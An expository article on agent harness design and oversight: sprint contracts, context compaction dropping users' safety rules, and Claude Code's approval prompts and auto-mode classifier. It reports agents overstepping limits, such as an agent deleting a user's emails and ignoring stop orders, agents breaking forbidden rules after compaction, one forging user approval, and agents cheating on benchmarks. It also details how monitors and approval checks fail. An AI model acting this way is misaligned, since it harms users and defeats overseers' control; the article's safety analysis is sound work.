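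### A contract before every sprint

In March 2026 Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a more elaborate harness, which was meant to build complete applications without human help. It had three agents:

- The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It stayed away from technical detail, because an early mistake there would spread to everything built on it.
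- The generator wrote the code in "sprints", taking one feature at a time.
- The evaluator used the running application in a browser, as a customer would, and looked for bugs.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it. The evaluator could object, and the two agents exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract". The contract for one feature, a level editor for a video game, had 27 test criteria. After the sprint, the evaluator graded the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score was below the pass mark, the sprint failed and the generator got a list of faults to fix.

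Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent by asking both for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes, cost $9 and produced games that didn't respond to the player's controls. The harness's three agents took six hours over ten sprints, cost $200 and produced a game that worked, though a wall in one level was too high to jump over. Reliable Data Engineering's *The Engineer Who Made Claude Build a DAW in 4 Hours* (2026) reproduces the post's cost figures.

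The evaluator was unreliable at first. It found real problems but approved the work anyway, and it rarely tested unusual cases. Rajasekaran repeatedly read its logs, looked for judgments he disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions.

### What Anthropic removed

The harness changed with each new model:

| Model | Context window | Division of work | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cleared between sessions | One feature per session | Agent tests each feature |
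| Claude Opus 4.5 | One session with compaction | One feature per sprint | Evaluator after each sprint |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One session with compaction | One long build | Evaluator after the build, then repairs |

The context resets went first, once Opus 4.5 no longer needed them. (Prabaker and Wilson's talk dates this improvement to Opus 4.6 instead.)

Rajasekaran's first attempt to cut the rest of the harness was radical and failed, so he switched to removing one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out while he was doing this, and he found he could drop the sprints with the new model. He kept the planner, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features. He also kept the evaluator but moved it to the end of the build. He considered it "unnecessary overhead" on tasks that the new model already handled well, but it still helped on harder ones.

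He tested the simpler harness by asking it to build a music production program. The run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70. At the first check, users could not drag clips along the timeline, and at the second, the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The run cost less than the six-hour one, but the two applications were different, so the price difference doesn't show how much dropping the sprints saved.

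The figures show how the timing of the checks changed. Ten sprints in six hours means a check about every 36 minutes. In the music run, the first check came after more than two hours of building, which had cost $71. The three rounds of checking cost $10.39 in total, about 8 percent of the cost of the run. More frequent checks would also have meant more contracts to negotiate and more interruptions, which these figures don't include.

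### What else the sprints were good for

Rajasekaran introduced the sprints to get better applications, and he judged their removal by the same standard. But the sprints should also have made the agents easier to supervise. A person could read one feature and its tests in a sitting, which is hard to do with two hours of continuous building. They could also stop the run after a failed sprint, before the generator built more features on top of the mistake. The contract recorded what the agents had agreed to build before they built it, so a reviewer could check the result against it.

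These safety benefits are an inference from how the harness worked. The post does not test them, and it reports no harm from removing the sprints. Nobody was using the stopping points for review, because the aim was to build applications without human intervention, so Anthropic gave up only a convenient place to add it. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, says that when people divide up a task in advance, the fixed structure lets designers add a step that rechecks an answer or screens for unsafe output, but makes the system hard to adapt to unusual requests.

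Early checks matter most when an agent's actions are hard to undo. A late check on a music program wastes money at worst. But suppose an agent updates 100 customer records an hour and misreads its instructions at the start of a six-hour job. A check every 36 minutes could stop it after 60 records, while a check at the end would come after 600.

Developers can get some of this back without sprints. Prabaker and Wilson say developers can easily make the harness pause for a person when the evaluator reaches a chosen condition. Anthropic's hosted agents also write every event to a log that sits outside the harness and survives if the harness crashes. The log is a fuller record than a set of contracts, but it is much longer and doesn't include criteria for success set in advance.

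### Process supervision and the bitter lesson

Some researchers had argued for stepwise work on safety grounds well before agents could build software. *The spectrum* (2022), from the research organization Ought, distinguishes outcome supervision, in which people train an AI system to produce results that score well, from process supervision, in which they judge whether each step is the right thing to do. Ought was working on literature reviews, where the system might assess whether each study was relevant, was a randomized trial and had an acceptable risk of bias. A reader can trust the conclusion because every step makes sense, even if nobody can check the final answer.

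Ought worried that under outcome supervision, a capable system would learn to make results look good, if necessary by tampering with whatever measured them. It called process supervision "safety by construction", but expected developers to drift away from this approach because they could "almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single measure. End-to-end training adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result, and the separate parts eventually lose their clear meaning.

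Anthropic's sprints only partly match process supervision. The evaluator checked small pieces of work, but it judged each piece by its result. Anthropic's team tried giving the evaluator a record of how the generator had worked, but decided against it because the generator's mistaken confidence could carry over to the evaluator. Withholding the record is a sensible way to find bugs, but it is close to the opposite of process supervision.

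The best-known argument on the other side is Sutton's (2019) essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton observes that AI researchers kept building human knowledge into their systems for chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. This helped at first, but progress leveled off, and general methods that could use much more computing power overtook the handmade ones. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of most researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game.

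Sprints are also human knowledge, borrowed from how software teams organize themselves. By Sutton's argument, they should have stopped helping as models improved, and with Opus 4.6 they apparently did. Ought accepted this history and still thought process supervision was worth developing for the most important uses. That is consistent with Sutton's essay, which is about which methods perform best and gives no reason to drop a step whose purpose is to let people check the work.

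There is some evidence that supervising the process can also improve performance. OpenAI trained two models to score solutions to math problems, one with feedback on each step and the other with feedback on whether the final answer was right. The model trained on step-by-step feedback was much more reliable, but OpenAI did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

### How much the steps still help

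Experiments from 2026 suggest that stronger models need less help with planning, though the pattern isn't uniform. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched individual parts of a harness on and off for four models. One part was a written plan that the model had to keep up to date. On a set of real software problems, the plan raised the weakest model's success rate from 13.6 to 25.2 percent. It lowered the success rates of the two strongest models by 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points, but also cut their costs by about 30 percent, mostly because they checked their own edits less. Fan and colleagues consider the skipped checks redundant.

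*OneDayAgent* (2026) tested dividing tasks into steps and checking the work, separately and together, using one fairly strong model. With neither, the agent scored 0.771 on a set of everyday tasks. Adding either one raised the score to about 0.804, and adding both raised it to 0.821. The combined gain was less than the sum of the separate gains, presumably because each method catches some of the same mistakes, and checking alone was the better value for money. *AblateCell* (2026) found a much larger effect in an agent that reruns published biology software and tests its components. When its developers merged the planning and executing agents into one, success fell from 88.9 to 65.4 percent and costs rose by 55 percent. Developers therefore can't assume that a task no longer needs to be divided into steps just because the model is new.

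A harness can also select which documents the model sees or show it everything. Fan and colleagues compared harnesses that trimmed or summarized old material with one that kept it all and stopped when the context window was full. Trimming raised the average success rate by 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window, because most jobs fit in the larger window.

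Selecting what the model reads can still help when the context window is large, but the model can increasingly do the selecting. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 answered 45.3 percent of questions correctly on a test of web research, and 61.6 percent when it could write code to filter what its tools returned. This probably weakens security. When developers choose the documents, they know what the model has read, and they can keep out confidential files or pages that an attacker may have written. An agent that does its own filtering needs access to all the documents first. None of these experiments measured leaks or attacks.

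### The case for a simpler harness

Every part of a harness can go wrong, so removing a part also removes its faults. A context reset adds cost and delay, and it works only if the handoff note contains everything the next agent needs. Anthropic's early harness could list hundreds of features at the start, and later sessions had to carry out any bad design decisions in that list.

A harness with fewer parts should also be easier to audit. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) observes that when prompts drive the whole loop, it is hard to tell which component made the agent succeed or fail. But it proposes separating the components so that developers can observe and test each one, which may not make the harness smaller. Auditing the harness also differs from auditing the work. After Anthropic dropped the sprints, it had a simpler harness to understand but a much bigger piece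 of work to inspect at the end.

Removing the sprints was probably an improvement for an application that an agent builds in a sandbox and a person tries out before using. But developers may remove real protections by the same method. *Agent Harness Design* advises them to prune "structure or boundaries" by asking what they can stop doing. *SHarP* (2026), a method for pruning harnesses, scores each module on task performance and token cost, neither of which would show that a module prevents a rare accident.

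Fan and colleagues' largest model solved more software problems, at about half the cost, when it had only a command line instead of purpose-built file tools. But the file tools also stopped the agent from overwriting files it had not read, and the command-line setup lost that check. Fan and colleagues kept the other safety checks on throughout and did not test how much they helped. Anthropic recommends keeping dedicated tools for actions that need a security boundary, because the harness can block or log a named action more easily than a free-form command.

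### Testing for the accident itself

A few researchers have measured what a safeguard prevents. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for office tasks in which ordinary code checks every proposed action against company policy. Without this check, the agent still completed 80 percent of its tasks, but the share of tasks without a policy violation fell from 95 to 90 percent, a difference of only one task out of 20. Still, a developer who looked only at completion would have seen no reason to keep the check.

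*Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) has stronger evidence, from simulated science tasks. Its harness included a check that blocked invalid actions, actions that had already failed repeatedly, and actions whose preconditions the agent had not met. The researchers defined these errors before the test. The errors occurred in 30 of 241 tasks without the check and in none with it. Each version was run only once, but the comparison measures the errors the check was meant to prevent.

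A developer could test Anthropic's sprints in a similar way by planting a mistake early in a job, running the job with and without sprints, and recording how much the agent built on the mistake before the evaluator or a person noticed it. If the stronger model noticed the mistake just as early without sprints, that would be a good reason to leave them out.

Some protections may not need a new test for every model. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gave agents multi-step projects in which users cancelled or redid steps. When the harness only told the agent which steps were still valid, more capable agents did better. When code blocked any booking that conflicted with the current state of the project, weak and strong agents did equally well. The block relied on the code's record of the project being accurate, but it did not depend on the agent's ability or willingness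 to follow instructions, including any that might drop out of its context in a long session.

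## Safety rules that are lost in long agent sessions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on her Mac mini, access to her email. She asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her post about the incident and describes the attached screenshot. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, Yue sent three messages ordering the agent to stop, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the deletions ended only when she killed every process on the Mac mini.

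Yue had used the same workflow for weeks on a small "toy inbox" without trouble. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that during compaction the agent "lost my original instruction". She did not think this was the full explanation. She had earlier removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she may have missed one and hasn't figured that part out. Compaction also doesn't readily explain why the agent ignored her stop messages, which she sent after it had started deleting emails.

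Reports differ on how much email Summer Yue lost to an OpenClaw agent. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, put the figure at over 200 emails, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) put it at "hundreds". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete her emails.

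Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Like the engineers who trusted Ariane 4's guidance units in a new rocket, she relied on a good record that applied only to the old conditions.

### How a rule comes to depend on the context window

When agents could work only briefly, their short sessions were an incidental safeguard. A person had to start each new piece of work and could repeat the instructions then. That person was also more likely to notice if something had gone wrong.

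Without compaction, Yue's agent would probably have stopped with the inbox half read. Compaction lets an agent work for hours on one request, so a user can state a rule once and leave. That takes much less effort than building the rule into the system, for example by letting the agent read emails but not delete them. But a rule that exists only in the conversation can work only while it is in the model's context.

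*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains why a lost rule tends to stay lost. Most agents store a full record of the session but work only from the latest summary, because summarizing the whole history at every step would be too slow and expensive. For a session of 800,000 tokens, the paper estimates that one new 100,000-token summary by the model Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore write each new summary from the previous one plus whatever has happened since. If one summary omits a rule, the next will too, unless someone repeats the rule or the agent finds it in a file.

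### Recreating the inbox

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could cause what Yue described. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a script then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion. The researchers produced 20 compacted sessions this way and continued each one five times, using a different phrase each time to tell the agent to keep going.

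The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it deleted some afterwards in 30 of the 100 continuations. It did so in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary omitted the rule (37 percent), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8 percent). These percentages are rough because there were only 20 different summaries. They make Yue's explanation plausible, but they can't establish what happened on her computer.

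Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 rules into other long histories. Some were about safety, such as asking before sending an email, and others were about style, such as using metric units. The summaries kept only 17 percent of the rules on average. The same model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept 98 percent in one setting and under 7 percent in another.

The hardest setting was also the least realistic. To make the chat histories long enough, the researchers joined an average of 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer might reasonably have treated a rule from the first conversation as out of date. But the methods also did badly with real instructions, and none kept more than 29 percent of the 126 rules that people had written in descriptions of software problems.

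### Company rules and general safety norms

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what agents do once a rule is lost. Each test began with a rule, continued with ordinary tasks until the harness compacted the session, and ended with a request that the rule forbade. For example, the rule might ban emails to anyone outside the company, and the final request might be to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program then checked whether the agent's action broke the rule.

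Chen ran 1,323 of these episodes with seven models, including some that tested deliberate attacks. Leaving those out, the shares of episodes in which the agent did the forbidden thing were:

| Model | No rule given | Rule in view | After compaction | Rule re-inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
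| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

No model broke a rule that was still in its context. Two models did worse after compaction than with no rule, and Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending task look normal while leaving out the objection to it. That may be right, but each figure for a single model comes from only 27 episodes. DeepSeek, for example, committed 16 violations after compaction and 10 with no rule. The evidence for the overall rise in violations is stronger, because a larger run with five of the models found an increase of 37 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 31 to 43.

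Compaction raised violations of the five company rules by an average of 50 points, compared with 6 points for the four general safety norms. The rise was 67 points for a rule to write emails only in English, 62 for the ban on outside emails and 43 for a spending limit of $100. No agent disclosed a customer's social security number or switched off security logging, even when the summary had left out the rule against it.

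Developers train models to refuse obviously harmful requests, so those refusals don't depend on the context window. But a company's spending limit isn't part of any model's training, so safety tests that check only for those refusals would miss most of this problem.

These sessions were artificial because they were short, Chen tightly limited the length of the summaries, and every session ended with a direct request for the forbidden action, which might be rare in practice. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the violation rate rose from 7 to 28 percent. But the problem also appeared with memory software that developers use. With the summarizing component of LangMem, DeepSeek's model broke the rules in 95 percent of 20 sessions. GLM-5.1, which had not broken any after compaction in the main test, broke them in 70 percent.

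### Deletion and length

A long session might weaken a rule even without compaction, because the model has more text to take into account. Chen used GLM-5.1 to separate the effect of length from that of compaction. The model never broke the rule when it was still in an uncompacted session of 5,900 tokens. When Chen replaced the session with a summary that left out the rule, the model broke it 60 percent of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the model again never broke it.

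The result also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. But the agent mattered too. DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93 percent of sessions when DeepSeek was the agent and 33 percent when Claude was, so Chen's conclusion that the summarizer causes the failure, not the agent, is a little too strong.

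This is good evidence that deletion alone can cause violations. It doesn't rule out an effect of length, since 5,900 tokens is very short for an agent session and Chen tested only one model. Two other studies looked at longer contexts without compaction.

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules and then had them investigate a fault in a web application. The longest sessions reached about 35,000 tokens. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73 percent of tests at turn 5 and 20 percent at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule.

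Gamage argues that prohibitions fade while requirements persist. One possible reason is that each reply containing a required incident number gives the model an example to follow, while a reply without bullet points gives no visible example of the ban. But Mistral mostly followed bans on headings, first-person pronouns and the word "however", so the pattern is less general than the title suggests. Nobody has shown that a ban on deleting files would fade like a ban on bullet points.

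In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) studied refusals that models learn in training. They padded simple multi-step tasks, some harmless and some harmful, with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant or loosely related text. Two models with very large context windows lost much of their ability by 100,000 tokens. At 200,000, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks had fallen from 80 to 40 percent, and Grok 4 Fast's had fallen to zero, even though its window holds two million tokens.

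GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5 to 40 percent, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent to either 10 percent or half its original rate (the abstract and the results section give different figures). Neither change is easy to interpret as a change in safety. GPT-4.1-nano was also failing at harmless tasks, so some of its extra refusals may have been confusion. Grok refused less but could no longer carry out the tasks. A model that refused less and kept its abilities would be more dangerous, but none of the four models tested did both. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate, and DeepSeek-V3.1 lost little ability on harmless tasks. All four models are now old, and newer ones seem to handle long contexts better.

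### Why benchmark scores hardly change

Developers usually judge compaction by whether the agent still completes its work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured both task completion and the loss of rules in the same agents. They used three benchmarks with jobs lasting many hours: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. They varied when the harness compacted the session, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

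Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. Its scores held up even in runs with 16 or more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse on the research papers when it compacted early.

The program-building task came with three rules against cheating. The agent could not copy the original program, use the internet or submit anything derived from the original. The first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, or about a third. The tenth left out nearly two. The instructions for writing the summary had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The models differed a great deal:

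| Model | Average number of rules missing (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Part of the rise from the first summary to the tenth may come from a change in the mix of models. The two GPT models generally compacted more often than Claude, so they probably account for more of the late summaries.

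GPT-5.4 thus lost more than half of its rules without scoring lower. Salle and colleagues attribute this to how benchmarks work: the goal is fixed, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's progress is saved in files on disk. If a summary leaves out a detail of the program, the agent can reread the files, but it can't recover a ban on internet access from the code it has written. The score doesn't reveal the loss because it depends on the finished program, which an agent can complete without knowing the rule.

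Ordinary users' sessions show a similar pattern. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent and found 269 user instructions that still applied when the harness compacted the session. The summaries kept 81 percent of them, compared with 17 percent in Wang and colleagues' tests, perhaps because Salle's were single coherent sessions and used different models. But the summaries lost 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone, such as "don't touch the payment code", compared with only 6 percent of those about what features to build.

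The study does not show that losing the rules caused harm. Some agents cheated when building programs, but they started before the first compaction, so a missing rule can't have caused them to start. An agent that is already cheating may be less likely to write the rule into its summary. Salle and colleagues tested only a few tasks from each benchmark and did not track what happened after the summaries in the real sessions.

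### Putting the rule back

The harness can keep a separate copy of a rule and add it back if compaction deletes it. In Chen's tests, the harness restored the rule's exact wording, about 47 tokens, after every compaction, and violations fell to zero for all seven models. The rule still worked when Chen added 15 irrelevant rules alongside it. The agents did not become overcautious either. In tests with three models, they completed 99 percent of similar requests that the rule allowed, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in its original place in the conversation.

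Some harnesses already protect the system message, the fixed instructions that a developer writes for the model, in this way. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message. When the same rule came from a user's message, violations of company rules rose by 50 points. They rose by 45 points when it came from the agent's stored memory and by 33 when it came from a document the agent had read. Yue typed her rule as an ordinary message, so it would not have had this protection.

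Re-insertion worked less well in the recreated inbox. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule right after compaction, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100. In one session, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

Chen's agents had to decide whether to carry out one clearly forbidden request. The inbox agent, which used a different model, had to avoid deleting any of hundreds of emails, and a single deletion counted as a failure. Its summary might also have already described the job as deleting them. Whatever caused the results to differ, re-insertion only ensures that the rule is in the model's context, whereas a permission enforced outside the model would hold even if the model ignored the rule.

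The harness also has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message as it arrived and add any standing instructions to a list. The list kept 90 to 95 percent of the rules, depending on the type of session, without changes to the main model. The rate was lowest, at 88 percent, for limits on what the agent may do, which are often the most important rules for safety. Users may still need to check that their important rules are on the list.

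### Do larger windows cure the problem?

Larger context windows prevent some of these failures. A session that fits in the window needs no compaction, and the recreated mailbox would fit easily into Claude Fable 5's million-token window. If Yue's inbox had also fit, her instruction would have stayed in context.

But people tend to give more capable agents longer jobs, as the law of stretched systems would predict, and a long enough job will fill any context window. Tirmazi and colleagues add that a model's reasoning often gets worse well before the window is full, so the usable part can be much smaller than advertised.

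In sessions long enough to need compaction, a larger context window means the harness compacts less often and has fewer chances to drop a rule. But each summary has to cover more material, and summaries hardly grow with the length of the session. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept up to about 90 percent of rules from 10,000-token tool-use sessions, but far fewer from 100,000-token ones.

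If each compaction keeps a rule with probability *r*, and nothing restores a lost rule, the chance that the rule survives *n* compactions is

*r*<sup>*n*</sup>

A context window several times larger may not protect a rule any better if it still needs compaction. Suppose a job takes ten compactions in a small window, and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping the rule. The rule then has a 35 percent chance of surviving the whole job. If a larger window needs only two compactions but each has a 60 percent chance of keeping the rule, its chance of surviving is 36 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the tradeoff over complete sessions. Even in a window large enough to avoid compaction, the rule could lose its effect while still in context, as the ban on bullet points did for Mistral's model.

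Lack of space isn't the main reason that summaries lose rules. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that compaction is equivalent to a known problem in communication theory, in which one person sends a single short message to another, who must use it to answer a question the sender hasn't seen. A summary must leave out some information, but a 47-token safety rule would fit in almost any summary. Models may get better at recognizing what to keep. GPT-5.4 dropped fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped far fewer than either, even though its context window was no larger than GPT-5.4's.

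## Approval prompts for coding agents

Nothing outside the model stopped Summer Yue's agent from deleting her emails. An approval prompt could have stopped it, even if the agent had lost her instruction. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for the user's approval by default before running most commands or changing a file.

The prompts were a deliberate safeguard, but they were practical because early coding agents did so little before they needed help anyway. As a side effect, the prompts limited an agent to as many risky actions as one person had time to approve. This limit held even if the user approved everything without reading it, because the agent stopped whenever the user walked away.

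Approval prompts took up much more of developers' time once agents could work for hours. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action spent about 142 seconds in total, or 8 seconds per action. At that pace, a job with 300 prompts would take 40 minutes of a developer's time, and she would have to stay at her desk until the job finished. One developer told Salerno, Gao and colleagues for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

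### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it run with full auto-approval about 20 percent of the time. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

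The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But between late September and early January, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that better models were only part of the reason. Users were probably also learning to trust the agent and giving it harder jobs.

Anthropic's researchers think experienced users had shifted from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but most interruptions had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching is also a poor defense against a command that does its damage in a second. And people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so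 the figures don't prove that individual users became more relaxed.

By the summer, many users had largely abandoned step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that:

- users approved 97 percent of permission prompts;
- 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks;
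- 62 percent had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands;
- 25 percent of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

Many of the rules were very broad. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost equivalent, since a program can do nearly anything. (It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule.)

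The 97 percent approval rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.9 percent of them. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, which is more telling. They may have rejected many because they wanted something different rather than because they saw a danger, but they were evidently still reading them. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, whereas a prompt often shows a single line of code.

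Users pay less attention to approval prompts when they see them repeatedly, which security researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let all actions run without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

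A sandbox can remove many prompts without removing the protection, because it limits what a command can reach. Anthropic reports that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent, a figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But users have to configure the sandbox for each new tool, and it doesn't suit jobs that need access to the internet or the rest of the computer. In the blog post *The AI Safety Paradox*, a programmer complains that Claude Code leaves its sandbox off by default.

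### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's other answer was to give the approval decision to a second AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the process in roughly these steps:

1. Reading and searching files needs no approval. Neither does editing files in the project folder, because developers can review and undo those edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions.
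2. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the second model, called the classifier. It gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If the classifier still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return.

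The classifier has to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (unused lines of work on the code), and the agent started deleting branches from the shared server. Auto mode should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on his own computer.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages either, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate filter scans that material before the agent reads it.

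On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to its documentation, it has since extended the change to terminal sessions on every plan, except for organizations that use its settings for American health-privacy law. Users can switch back to manual approval. They can also forbid particular actions or require a prompt for them, and these rules still apply in auto mode. Rules that allow almost any command do not apply, so auto mode is stricter in that respect for users who had written one.

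In March Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| Version | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning step removed nearly all the needless blocks but more than doubled the share of overreaching actions that got through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff, which may have been the safer choice overall, because a check that stopped one ordinary action in 12 might have led many users to turn it off.

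### One dangerous command per tester

The main evidence for changing the default is a controlled study of 1,053 testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands.

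The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, while keeping every prompt. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, so the commands that got past auto mode were also harder for people to spot.

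Human testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

Several things limit 13.6 percent as a general measure of human attention. Anthropic, which benefits when customers let its agents run longer, paid for the study and published it. The testers were not working in their own code, so they had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more alert, but it may also have made the session feel like an exercise. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or auto mode blocked in this study, which matters because a tester who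 refused everything would have scored 100 percent.

A planted command has no connection with the user's request, so it may also be easier for a classifier to spot than real overreach, which often looks like a sensible next step. The March test used 52 real cases that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so people had caught at least some of them at the prompt. Auto mode missed 17 percent of the cases, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. Anthropic has since improved the classifier, so the March figure may be out of date.

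The study also compares auto mode with typical users, not careful ones. A developer who reads every command and refuses 95 percent of the dangerous ones would do better than auto mode did. Anthropic concedes this in its March post, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

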